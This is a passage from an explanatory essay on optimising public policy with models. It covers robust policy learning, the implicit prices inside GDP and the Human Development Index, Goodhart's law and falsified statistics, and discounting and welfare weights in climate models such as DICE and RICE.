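Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little. The worst cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the result depends on treating those models as plausible. The 100 combinations tested are also not independent, because they were built from published components, and if the published literature shares a mistake, every test will contain it.

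Officials have little experience with the approach, despite its appeal. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) reports that climate modellers often analyse uncertainty but rarely use the analysis directly to design robust policies.

A version of the method compares every new policy with the existing one. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, about releasing people before trial. The system follows fixed rules, so no records show what would have happened if it had scored the same person differently, and many models of those missing results fit the data equally well. The researchers looked for the rule that did best under the least favourable of these models, while limiting the chance of doing worse than the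 existing rule.

Researchers applied one method to 1,891 cases from a field experiment on pretrial risk scoring. The method recommended classifying more people as low risk when they gave each new violent crime a fairly low weight, but kept the existing scoring rule when they gave it a high one. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the system's overall recommendation between cash bail and release on a signature. The method's guarantee covers the average result, so a new rule that met it could still be worse for a particular group.

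This kind of caution can also improve results. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) applies a related method to the scores the US military gave regions during the Vietnam War. In some settings with very noisy data, the cautious policy did better on average than one learned without the safety constraint.

### Does caution protect the status quo?

The main objection to these safeguards is that they treat past policy as safe. Suppose a region has always given its poorest districts half as much school funding per pupil as the rest, so its records contain no example of equal funding. A limit on the speed of change would delay equal funding, an uncertainty penalty would lower its score, and quantilisation based on the region's own past would never choose it. The existing policy would receive no uncertainty penalty for the harm it does to pupils in the poor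 districts, because the model can predict that harm precisely.

The same safeguards can rule out large changes that people need. O'Neill and colleagues cite studies which find that meeting everyone's basic needs with sustainable resource use would require substantial changes to the systems that provide for those needs. A search that allows only small departures from current policy could not find a plan that makes such changes.

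An unchanged policy can still lead to unfamiliar outcomes. If emissions continue at their present rate, for example, the climate will move outside the conditions in the historical data, so the existing policy should carry an uncertainty penalty too. Rennels and colleagues show that a cautious rule can then favour rapid change. Under their most robust path, peak warming was between 1.8 and 2.6°C depending on the model, while across all the paths it reached as much as 5°C.

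Analysts can also change what counts as ordinary. The list could include regions that fund their schools equally, or plans that a citizens' panel considers fair. This would remove the bias towards one region's history, but whoever draws up the list would have the same kind of power as the person who sets a limit on a policy lever.

Small reversible trials address the objection most directly, because they produce the missing data. The policy with a predicted value of 12 ± 4 lost to the familiar one at 10 ± 1, but a pilot in a few districts might measure the new policy's value with a standard error of 2. If the pilot also gives 12, the combined estimate is 12 ± 1.8, and the penalised score rises from 8 to 10.2, enough to beat the familiar policy's 9. If the pilot gives 8, the combined estimate is 8.8 ± 1.8 and the score falls to 7, so the government keeps the familiar policy and only the pilot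 districts have borne the loss.

Trials have the same limits as other pilots, and some policies, such as a new currency, cannot start small. Trials also take time, and any harm from the existing policy continues in the meantime. That harm is sometimes harder to reverse than the new policy. A government can lift a five-year logging ban if the ban proves too costly, but it cannot restore primary forest felled while it waited for better data.

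## What happens when GDP or the Human Development Index is the target?

The objective determines the direction of a policy search, within the limits set by safeguards. The most common choice is GDP, the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Kuhn, Eker and colleagues call GDP per head by far the most widely used indicator of well-being, even though it is heavily criticised (*Global systems analysis for understanding the drivers of sustainable wellbeing*).

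GDP includes government services such as schools, mostly at what they cost to provide, and an estimate of the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes. It excludes leisure and nearly all unpaid housework and childcare. If two parents look after their own children, GDP includes nothing for this work, but if each pays the other $20,000 a year to do it, GDP rises by $40,000.

GDP also doesn't subtract damage or depletion. Felling a forest adds the value of the timber, but nothing is deducted for the lost trees. The UN Statistical Commission adopted new accounting rules in March 2025 that treat the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. But that cost is deducted only from net domestic product (GDP minus depreciation and depletion), so optimising policy for GDP would still favour felling the forest.

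GDP is useful as a target because nearly every country publishes it, and people in richer countries usually live longer and get more schooling. But this is partly because their governments spent money on clinics and schools. An optimiser that maximises GDP will fund these only where its model predicts that the spending will raise output, so it would generally not fund treatment for pensioners.

### The exchange rate inside the Human Development Index

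The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, adds health and education to income. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current formula. Each dimension becomes an index between 0 and 1:

$$I_H = \frac{L - 20}{85 - 20}, \qquad I_E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{E}{18} + \frac{M}{15}\right), \qquad I_Y = \frac{\ln Y - \ln 100}{\ln 75{,}000 - \ln 100}$$

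Here $L$ is life expectancy at birth. $E$ is the number of years of schooling that a child starting school can expect, and $M$ is the average number that adults have had. $Y$ is gross national income per head, which is GDP plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. UNDP adjusts it for differences in prices. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three:

$$\text{HDI} = (I_H \, I_E \, I_Y)^{1/3}$$

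Benin, for example, had a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806 per head in 2023. Its health, education and income indices were 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, which gave it an HDI of 0.515.

UNDP set the index's minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one, and its maximum for schooling at 18 years because that usually leads to a master's degree. It set the income minimum as low as $100 because official figures miss much of what very poor people produce for themselves. Income above $75,000 does not raise the index. UNDP uses the logarithm of income because it expects each extra dollar to expand people's capabilities (what they are able to do and be) by less than the one before.

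The formula never mentions a price for a year of life, but it contains one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \text{HDI} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\ln(L - 20) + \ln I_E + \ln \ln (Y/100)\big] + \text{constant}$$

One more year of life expectancy raises the right side by $1/\big(3(L-20)\big)$. One more dollar of income per head raises it by $1/\big(3\,Y \ln(Y/100)\big)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of dollars that have the same effect as a year of life:

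$$\text{dollars per year of life} = \frac{Y \ln(Y/100)}{L - 20}$$

For small changes, in a country with an income of $1,000 per head and a life expectancy of 60, each extra year of life expectancy adds as much to the HDI as about $58 of yearly income per head. In a country with an income of $50,000 per head and a life expectancy of 80, the equivalent is about $5,200. In the poorer country, a policy that cut life expectancy by a year but raised yearly income per head by $70 would still raise the HDI, so an optimiser would accept it.

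People with more money can give up more of it, which explains part of the gap. But the price also rises as a share of income, from 5.8% in the poor country to 10.4% in the rich one. Above $75,000 the price has no limit, because extra income adds nothing to the index and any gain in life expectancy outweighs any loss of income down to that ceiling.

### Ravallion's criticism

The World Bank economist Martin Ravallion published these implicit prices in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). In 2010, UNDP had changed the HDI from a simple average of its three indices to their geometric mean, partly so that high income could not fully make up for bad health. Ravallion showed that the change had also greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries. With the income minimum of the time, $163, a year of life was worth about 50 cents in the index for Zimbabwe and nearly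 $9,000 for the richest countries. He warned that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could still improve its HDI with a little economic growth.

The same problem arises when a search covers several countries. If Benin's life expectancy rises by one year, its HDI rises by 0.0042. In Brunei, which is much richer, the same gain adds 0.0050. An optimiser that maximised the average HDI of two countries like these would therefore give the extra year to the richer one. If the HDI were a simple average of its three indices, the gain would be 0.0051 in both countries.

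Ravallion also objected that the index values schooling far above its economic return. With the current formula, one more year of average adult schooling in Benin counts as much as 3.4 years of life expectancy, or about $1,170 of income per head, which is nearly a third of the country's average income. He suggested instead adding up the three dimensions after giving each one diminishing returns, which would avoid most of these results.

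Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi answered the HDI's critics in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011). They argued that the HDI measures capabilities and does not put a price on life. The index includes income only as a stand-in for capabilities other than health and education. An extra $58 expands those capabilities much more for a poor person than for a rich one, so comparing dollar amounts between countries is misleading.

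This reply works reasonably well for an index that people read in a yearly report, but it does not help once the index is an objective. An optimiser chooses between a clinic and a road by comparing their effects on the score, so the exchange rate decides the choice whatever the designers meant by it. The reply also does not justify counting a year of life for more in Brunei than in Benin, since that comparison involves no dollars.

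Other weights would give other prices. *Human development, population, and environmental burden* (2023), a journal article that criticises the HDI for having a dozen arbitrary parameters, proposes a Development Progress Index:

$$\text{DPI} = L^{1} \, E^{0.659} \, G^{0.142}$$

$E$ and $G$ are the education and income measures. The weights come from how fast each quantity grew worldwide between 2000 and 2019. Life expectancy rose by 7.79% and income by 54.88%, so the weight on income is 7.79 divided by 54.88. This assumes that humanity balances its efforts until the last bit of progress in each dimension is equally valuable, which the article states is a strong assumption. Income may have grown faster simply because it is easier to raise.

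| Income per head | Life expectancy | Price of a year of life in the HDI | Price in the Development Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60 | $58 | $117 |
| $10,000 | 70 | $920 | $1,010 |
| $50,000 | 80 | $5,200 | $4,400 |

In the poorest case, the proposed index places twice as much monetary value on an extra year of life as the other index does. A health programme that adds one year to life expectancy and costs each person the equivalent of $80 a year would pass under the proposed index but fail under the other.

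### What an average hides

GDP per head and the HDI both use national averages. Suppose a country has ten people. Nine earn $10,000 and one earns $60,000. A policy raises the rich person's income to $80,000 but costs everyone else $1,000. Average income rises by 7%, although nine of the ten people have lost a tenth of their income.

UNDP's inequality-adjusted index is meant to register such losses. It multiplies each dimension's index by $1 - A$, where

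$$A = 1 - \frac{g}{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary mean and $g$ is the geometric mean of the individual values. If everyone has the same income, the two means are equal and $A$ is zero. As incomes become more unequal, $g$ falls further below $\mu$. Nepal's HDI for 2023 was 0.622, and adjusting for inequality in income, schooling and length of life reduced it to 0.437.

| | Nine people earn | One person earns | Mean income | Income index | Inequality-adjusted income index |
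|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | 0.757 | 0.604 |
| Policy A | $9,000 | $80,000 | $16,100 | 0.768 | 0.534 |
| Policy B | $10,000 | $20,000 | $11,000 | 0.710 | 0.692 |

The adjustment correctly counts policy A as a loss. But it also counts policy B as a large gain, even though policy B takes $40,000 from the rich person and gives it to nobody. This happens because UNDP applies the full discount for inequality to an index that already uses the logarithm of average income. When the rich person earns more, the discount grows faster than that logarithm. At a mean income of $15,000, an extra dollar for anyone who earns more than about $18,700 lowers the adjusted index, even if nobody else loses anything.

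This hardly matters when UNDP uses the index to describe countries, but an optimiser could raise the index by destroying income at the top. Multiplying the discount by plain average income would avoid this, because the product is $g$, which rises whenever anybody earns more. The social welfare function should set how much extra weight the poorest get.

The adjusted index also does not measure whether the same people suffer every disadvantage. A country where the poorest people are also the sickest and least educated can have the same score as one where these disadvantages affect different people. UNDP says that correcting this would require a single survey with all the data for each person, which many countries lack.

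### What other indicators would reward

UNDP's planetary pressures-adjusted HDI multiplies the HDI by a factor that falls as carbon dioxide emissions and raw material use per person rise. China emitted 8.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person in 2023 and used 24.9 tonnes of materials per person, which reduced its score from 0.797 to 0.644.

This index also implies a trade-off between emissions and life expectancy. At China's level of pressure and a life expectancy of 80, cutting emissions by one tonne per person raises the index as much as adding nearly a year and a half of life expectancy. The figure depends on the scale, which runs from zero to the highest level any country has reached since 1990. For emissions, that was 76.61 tonnes per person in Qatar in 1997. A lower maximum would give each tonne more weight, and UNDP notes that country rankings are sensitive to the choice of maximum.

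An optimiser could also exploit how the index counts emissions. The index assigns emissions to the country where they occur, so a government could improve its score by closing its steelworks and importing steel, while the emissions continued elsewhere. The measure of materials doesn't have this gap, because it counts the materials used to produce everything a country finally consumes, including imports.

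Years of Good Life is an alternative indicator that counts the years a person can expect to live in acceptable conditions. Kuhn and colleagues built it into a system dynamics model of the world, where it depends on how long people live and how many are out of poverty and meet basic standards of health and cognition. If people live for 70 years and meet the standards for 60% of that time, they have 42 good years. The unit is easy to understand, and analysts can calculate the indicator separately for women and men or for any other group.

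With this objective, a luxury for someone who is already well off adds nothing, so the search would concentrate on survival and basic needs. But any measure with a threshold favours people just below it. UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index, for example, counts a household as poor if it lacks at least a third of a weighted list of necessities. In UNDP's invented population of twenty people, the poverty score is 0.450. One household has seven people who lack 72% of the list, and another has five who lack 39%. Giving both electricity and clean water to the first household would reduce the score by 0.039, while giving them to the second would reduce it by 0.097, because its members would no longer count as poor. An optimiser with money for only one household would therefore choose the second, even though it is smaller and less deprived.

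Some indices also reward improvement itself. The Average Wellbeing Index in Earth4All, a successor to the World3 model, combines workers' disposable income, public spending per head, the gap between owners' and workers' incomes, and global warming. It also includes its own growth over the past five years, which represents people's sense of progress. A search for the highest score in 2050 could therefore favour delaying improvements until after 2045. Kuhn and colleagues call the index "somewhat arbitrary in its composition" and object that it cannot be used to show how well-being differs between groups.

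A government could instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. This lets people weigh health, income and free time for themselves. In guidance published in 2021, the UK Treasury valued one extra point for one person for one year at about £13,000, so the exchange rate between life satisfaction and money is at least explicit. However, answers depend on expectations as well as conditions. People who have lived with a hardship for years may report being satisfied, and ending it would then add little to the measured total. If the policy levers included control over the news, changing people's expectations might be an easier way to raise the scores than improving their lives.

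A dashboard lists the indicators separately instead of combining them into a single score. The optimiser then returns a Pareto front, the set of policies for which no indicator can be improved without worsening another. If officials add up the indicators to choose a policy from this set, they again trade one indicator against another at hidden rates, as a single score does.

Official bodies have recently been moving towards more indicators. In May 2025, the UN Secretary-General appointed an expert group, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, to recommend a small set of measures to complement GDP. UNDP still presented the HDI with its three usual dimensions in February 2026, but its *Towards Peace with Nature*, a preview of its 2026 report, announces two new measures. The Nature Relationships Index covers how far societies create the conditions for a relationship between people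 and nature that benefits both. The Multi-Hazards Environmental Index maps small areas where heat, flooding or drought coincides with low human development, to show where money for adaptation is most needed. The second index could guide spending well, but it would be a risky objective because a government could improve a district's score by moving poor residents elsewhere as well as by building flood defences.

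### Two indices in the same world model

Bäckvall and Johansson tested how much the choice of index matters by giving a learning program two rewards in World3. They probably did the work for a bachelor's project at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. KTH's project list for spring 2025, *Projektvalskatalog EF112X kandidatexamensarbete inom elektroteknik (15 hp) våren 2025*, includes a project in which a pair of students choose a reward linked to a UN sustainability goal and train a program to pursue it in part of World3.

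Bäckvall and Johansson used two rewards, a modified HDI and a modified Human Sustainable Development Index, in an adapted version of PyWorld3, which reproduces World3 in Python. The original Human Sustainable Development Index adds carbon emissions per head to the HDI's three dimensions. *The World3 model revisited in Python* describes PyWorld3 as having 12 stocks, or 29 including the model's delays.

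The learning program controlled two settings, one for consumption and one for capital, using a method called roll-out. Before each decision, it simulated what would follow from the available settings for some time ahead. A previously trained neural network then estimated how good each resulting state was. The program took the best first step and repeated the process.

The program used up natural resources faster when its reward was the HDI. When the reward was the sustainability index, the population stayed higher and society collapsed later. Bäckvall and Johansson conclude that an index that includes sustainable resource use fits World3's dynamics better, and that long-term planning should consider the environment.

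As in the AYS climate studies, changing the reward changed the path through the same model, but this is weak evidence about the real world. In World3, running down resources and polluting eventually cause collapse, so an index that penalises them starts with an advantage. The sustainable path also delayed the collapse longer but did not prevent it.

Maximising the HDI need not have led to faster depletion, even in World3. A collapse shortens lives and reduces income, so a program that gave full weight to the distant future would avoid one to keep the HDI high. Environmental indicators are most useful when the program covers only a few decades, because they reward saving resources whose loss will hurt people later. The program's time horizon and discount rate can therefore matter as much as which index it maximises.

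Both indices also leave out population size, because they use averages. The higher population under the sustainability index is a side effect, and calling it an improvement requires a further judgement about how many people there should be.

### Goodhart's law

So far this section has treated the figures themselves as reliable. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed what is now called Goodhart's law: a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

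This can happen without any dishonesty. Zoundi, of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, reports that Brunei has committed to measuring its quality of life using the HDI and aims to be among the world's top ten countries by 2035. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* ranks Brunei joint 60th, with a score of 0.837. Costa Rica scores 0.833 with less than a third of Brunei's income, because its people live five and a half years longer and its children can expect more schooling.

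Brunei's income of $75,827 per head is already above the index's income ceiling, so further growth would not directly raise its score. The fastest way to raise the score is probably to increase expected years of schooling. One more expected year counts as much as 2.2 more years of life expectancy, and the measure depends on current enrolment, which a government can change quickly. Keeping teenagers in school for longer would raise the score whether or not they learned anything. Nothing suggests that Brunei plans to do this, but an optimiser targeting the index would soon find this strategy.

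Officials may also change the figures themselves. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared the growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light that satellites recorded. More economic activity usually produces more light, and governments cannot edit the satellite data. He found that the same increase in light went with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. At that rate, true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%.

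The comparison is indirect, since an autocracy's economy might need less light for each dollar of output. Martínez tested many such explanations, and they did not account for the gap. The pattern was also stronger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating. For example, it was absent in countries that were poor enough to qualify for a type of cheap World Bank loan and could lose it by reporting a higher income.

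In January 2017, the governor of the Chinese province of Liaoning admitted that local governments there had falsified their finances for several years, in a system where growth helped officials win promotion. In 2021 the World Bank ended its *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company. Several governments had made improving their rank an official goal. A law firm's investigation concluded that staff had altered China's data in the 2018 edition, which raised its rank from 85th to 78th.

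False figures can also distort policy recommendations when the analyst has no intention of deceiving anyone. Suppose an analyst trains a model on growth in many countries, and the autocracies among them overstate theirs. The model will attribute the extra growth to features those countries share, such as press censorship. If press freedom is one of the policy levers, the optimiser will recommend censorship. A government that followed this advice would find it easier to report the predicted growth, whether or not it occurred. Satellite data on night-time lights could reveal the error, but only as long as nobody is judged by those data.

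## How are gains to different people and generations weighed?

GDP per head counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, but a social welfare function does not have to. It is a formula that turns the well-being of many people into one number for comparing policies, so it determines how much a gain to one person counts against a loss to another. Suppose a country of three people must choose between three policies, which would lead to these yearly incomes in thousands of dollars:

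| Policy | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Plain sum | Atkinson measure | Income of the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 110 | 150 | 32.1 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 40 | 65 | 120 | 33.9 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Each rule picks a different winner. The plain sum favours A, which produces the most income in total. Looking only at the worst-off person favours C, even though total income under C is only 40% of that under A. Economists call this rule Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a measure that covers the ground between the two:

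$$W = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the income of person $i$, $n$ is the number of people and $\varepsilon$ is the aversion to inequality. $W$ is the income that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual distribution. When $\varepsilon$ is 0, $W$ is the ordinary average. When it is 1, as in the table, $W$ is the geometric mean, and an extra dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income. When it is 2, the dollar counts four times as much. As $\varepsilon$ grows, $W$ approaches the lowest income. In this example, A has the highest $W$ when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, B when it is between 1 and 4, and C when it is 5.

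People can choose the same $\varepsilon$ for different reasons. A utilitarian wants the largest total well-being, and may set $\varepsilon$ above zero because an extra $1,000 improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's. Evidence about people's lives can partly test that claim. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse off even when the gains in well-being are equal, and no survey could show whether this is right.

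### Discounting and the Ramsey rule

Most climate policies cost money now and bring benefits later, so the objective also needs weights for people who live at different times. Economists usually mark down future gains and losses by a yearly discount rate. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, splits this rate into parts:

$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

- $r$ is the discount rate on money and goods.
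- $\delta$ is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later.
- $g$ is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
- $\eta$ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people become richer. It does the same job between generations as $\varepsilon$ does between people.

If consumption grows by 2% a year, an extra dollar does about 2% less good each year when $\eta$ is 1, and about 4% less when $\eta$ is 2. The term $\eta g$ discounts future money because its recipients will be richer, while $\delta$ discounts their well-being itself.

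Suppose a policy would prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years. That benefit is worth $1 million divided by $(1+r)^{100}$ today, where $r$ is the annual discount rate. This is about $249,000 at a rate of 1.4% and about $4,700 at 5.5%. A government that used 5.5% would not spend even $5,000 now to prevent the damage.

The lower rate comes from Nicholas Stern, an economist whose 2006 review for the British government called for rapid cuts in emissions. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives 1.4% as his preferred rate. The higher rate matches the rate in the 2007 version of DICE, Yale economist William Nordhaus's climate model.

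| | $\delta$ | $\eta$ | $g$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's review | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| DICE, 2007 version | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | 5.5% |

In a draft of the 2023 version, Nordhaus uses a discount rate that averages 3.9% between 2020 and 2100, rather than 5.5%. At that rate, the same damage would be valued at about $22,000.

The growth term explains more of the gap between Stern and DICE than $\delta$ does, although people often describe the dispute as one about $\delta$. Over a century, the growth term divides the value of a dollar by about 3.6 in Stern and about 52 in DICE, while $\delta$ divides it by 1.1 in Stern and 4.4 in DICE.

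When the right discount rate is uncertain, the present values under each possible rate should be averaged, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose 1.4% and 5.5% are equally likely. The average present value of $1 million received in 100 years is then about $127,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.1%, below the midpoint of 3.45%. The longer the period, the closer this single rate comes to the lower of the two. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) includes this effect by letting the discount rate fall as uncertainty about growth builds up.

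### Should market interest rates decide?

Stern argued that the only good reason for a positive $\delta$ is that humanity might die out before the benefits arrive. His rate of 0.1% a year implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the next century. With a $\delta$ of 3%, the well-being of someone alive in 100 years counts for about a nineteenth as much as that of someone alive today.

Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that a model's discount rate should match the returns people earn on their investments, because climate policy competes with other uses of money. At a return of 5%, less than $8,000 invested today would grow to $1 million in 100 years, enough to pay for the damage in the example. Spending $249,000 to prevent the damage would then be wasteful. This argument assumes that somebody sets up the fund, that nobody spends it for a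 century, and that money can make up for the loss. The last assumption is doubtful if the loss is a death or an extinct species.

Nordhaus also applied Stern's values to a hypothetical "wrinkle" in the climate that would reduce output by 0.01% every year from 2200 onwards. He calculated that, under these values, it would be worth giving up 15% of the world's consumption for one year, or about $7 trillion at the time, to prevent this. The figure is so large because the losses never end and each year's loss counts nearly as much as the one before. Applying the same values to all investment would nearly double the world's net savings rate and cut current consumption by about 14%.

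He also objected that poorer people would be making sacrifices for richer ones. In Stern's projections, average consumption rises from $7,600 a year to $94,000 in 2200. Severe climate damage would reduce the 2200 figure to about $81,000, still more than ten times the present level. A rule based only on the welfare of the worst-off generation would favour spending more on people alive today. However, these are world averages, and some of the people harmed by warming in 2200 may be much poorer than today's average person.

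Nordhaus then ran his model with three sets of values:

| Run | $\delta$ | $\eta$ | Best carbon price in 2005, per ton of carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's own values | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17 |
| Stern's $\delta$ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 |
| Stern's $\delta$, with $\eta$ adjusted to fit market returns | 0.1% | 2.25 | $20 |

The last run gives almost equal weight to the well-being of all generations, but the resulting carbon price is still low. With growth of 2%, its discount rate is about 4.6%, close to the 5% of the first run. Nordhaus therefore showed that a low $\delta$ alone does not justify rapid emissions cuts, because the case for them also depends on how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people.

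Whether market returns should set the discount rate is a moral question, because those returns reflect how living people trade their own present against their own future. People born in 2150 have no part in today's markets. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, a draft of the 2024 article, accept part of this point, writing that their approach does not defend the existing distribution of income, just as a marine biologist does not judge what whales eat. But a government that adopts the model's best carbon price is using the model to decide what to do. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, notes that weights chosen to match markets would need a moral justification before anyone could use them to conclude what a government should do.

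### How DICE finds the best amount of warming

DICE treats the whole world as one economy and works in five-year steps. Its levers are the share of output that the world invests and the share of emissions that it avoids, which a carbon price can also set. The objective is

$$W = \sum_t L(t)\, \frac{c(t)^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\, \Pi(t)$$

where $c$ is consumption per person, $L$ is population and $\Pi$ is the discount factor, which shrinks over time. Population follows United Nations projections, so the optimiser cannot change it. The 2023 draft gives the damage from warming as a share of world output:

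$$\Omega = 0.003467\, T^2$$

In the damage formula, the world loses 3.1% of its output at 3 °C above the temperature of 1765, and doubling the warming quadruples the loss. Of that 3.1%, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies, 1 point from research on tipping points and 0.5 points from the authors' judgement about effects that the studies leave out. The authors warn that the formula is unsuitable above 4 °C.

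Avoiding emissions also costs output. Eliminating them entirely would have cost 11% of output in 2020, but halving them only about 1.8%, because the first cuts are the cheapest. The optimiser increases the cuts until avoiding one more tonne costs as much as the discounted damage from that tonne, known as the social cost of carbon. Since both the damage and the cost of cuts rise faster and faster, the best policy lies between doing nothing and stopping all emissions at once.

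The optimal amount of warming has changed considerably between versions of Nordhaus's model. His 2006 run allowed 1.8 °C between 2000 and 2100, or roughly 2.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The 2016 version recommended about 3.5 °C by 2100. According to *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, the 2016 optimum was 0.2 °C higher than the 2013 one. The 2023 draft gave 2.7 °C and the published article 2.6 °C, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. Between the 2016 and 2023 versions, the estimated damage nearly doubled, the discount rate fell slightly, and the model became able to reduce gases other than carbon dioxide.

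The 2023 draft also shows how the results change with the discount rate and the damage estimate:

| Assumption | Best warming in 2100 | Social cost of carbon in 2020, per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 2.73 °C | $53 |
| Constant discount rate of 5% | 3.03 °C | $33 |
| 4% | 2.88 °C | $51 |
| 3% | 2.62 °C | $87 |
| 2% | 2.22 °C | $170 |
| 1% | 1.85 °C | $429 |
| Standard discounting, about three times the damage | 1.93 °C | $132 |

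The social cost of carbon varies much more than the optimal level of warming, partly because DICE limits how fast emissions can fall. The share of emissions avoided can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years. With a discount rate of either 1% or 2%, the optimiser cuts emissions as fast as this limit allows until 2040, so both rates lead to the same policy over that period and the same carbon price in 2040, $176.

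The objective is also nearly flat around its maximum. In the published version, the best policy is worth $119.7 trillion more than current policies, while the best policy that keeps warming below 2 °C is worth $107.3 trillion more. The difference is about 0.2% of the total value of present and future consumption. DICE therefore gives strong support for doing more than current policies, but only weak support for choosing 2.6 °C over 2 °C. Adding a small cost missing from the damage formula could make 2 °C the better choice.

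### Revisions to DICE

For the table's row with three times the damage, Barrage and Nordhaus used Howard and Sterner's estimate that 3 °C of warming reduces output by 9%. They have reservations about its sample and methods but call it a reasonable pessimistic view. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* reached its title's conclusion using DICE-2013, so one can support strict targets without abandoning this kind of model.

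*The mortality cost of carbon* added deaths from changing temperatures to the 2016 version and left the discount rate and the original damage formula unchanged. Measuring deaths per tonne of emissions doesn't require putting a price on a life, but finding the best carbon price does, because optimisation needs a single score that trades deaths against consumption, as with the HDI.

Another study, *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, rebuilt every part of the calculation in a new model. With a near-term discount rate of 2%, it estimated a social cost of $185 per tonne, with a range from $44 to $413. The central estimate was 3.6 times the figure that the US government was using. The published version of DICE gives $176 at a constant 2%. Barrage and Nordhaus conclude that different models produce quite similar estimates once they use the same discount rate. But the models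 are based on overlapping research, so they may share its gaps.

The standard discount rate in the published version starts at 4.5%, and more than half of it is a risk premium, which has nothing to do with how much future people matter. Barrage and Nordhaus begin with a safe return of 2% and add half of the 5% premium that investors earn on risky assets. They assume, on what they admit is thin evidence, that cutting emissions brings somewhat larger benefits in futures where the economy has done well. If the benefits were unrelated to the state of the economy, the risk premium would disappear and the near-term rate would be about 2%. If the benefits were largest in futures where the economy had done badly, emissions cuts would act like insurance and the rate would be lower still.

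### Negishi weights

DICE treats everyone alive at a given time as one average person, so it cannot distinguish a loss in Malawi from a loss of the same size in Switzerland. Models with several regions can, but if $\eta$ is above zero and every person counts equally, moving a dollar from a rich region to a poor one always raises the score. An optimiser that could make such transfers would keep making them until average consumption was the same everywhere.

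Many modellers thought that transfers on this scale were politically unrealistic. In RICE, the regional version of DICE, they prevented them with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi. A region's weight is the inverse of what an extra dollar is worth to a person there:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{u'(c_i)}$$

Here $u'(c_i)$ is the extra well-being from one more dollar when consumption is $c_i$. With $\eta$ equal to 1, this is $1/c_i$, so the weight is $c_i$. If people in the North consume $50,000 a year and people in the South consume $5,000, an extra dollar does ten times as much good in the South, but each northerner's well-being gets ten times the weight. The two effects cancel out, so moving money between the regions does not improve the optimiser's objective. If $\eta$ is 2, the northerner's weight is a hundred times the southerner's.

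The weights also lead to a single carbon price for the whole world, which reduces emissions at the lowest monetary cost. The cheapest way to cut emissions can be very different from the way that least reduces well-being. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions costs $100 in the North and $60 in the South. The cut in the South is cheaper, but $60 is 1.2% of one person's yearly consumption there, while $100 is only 0.2% of a northerner's. Budolfson and Dennig cite a proof that a single world price is generally best only if the analyst ignores distribution or rich countries compensate poor ones.

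Defenders of Negishi weights say the weights describe markets and do not express a moral view. Negishi proved that a competitive market produces the same result as maximising a suitably weighted sum of people's utilities, so the method is a convenient way to calculate what markets would do with an efficient carbon price and no transfers. Lang reports that Nordhaus has written that if the existing distribution of wealth is unacceptable, the maximisation is merely an algorithm with no moral force.

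Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objects that the weights freeze the present distribution of income between regions and that most users of the models have never heard of the weights. Lang lists further criticisms. The models treat an extra dollar as less valuable to richer people when comparing generations, but not when comparing countries. RICE also changes its weights in every period to keep them in balance, which distorts how much each region saves. As a result, its solution may be inefficient, meaning that someone could gain without anyone else losing.

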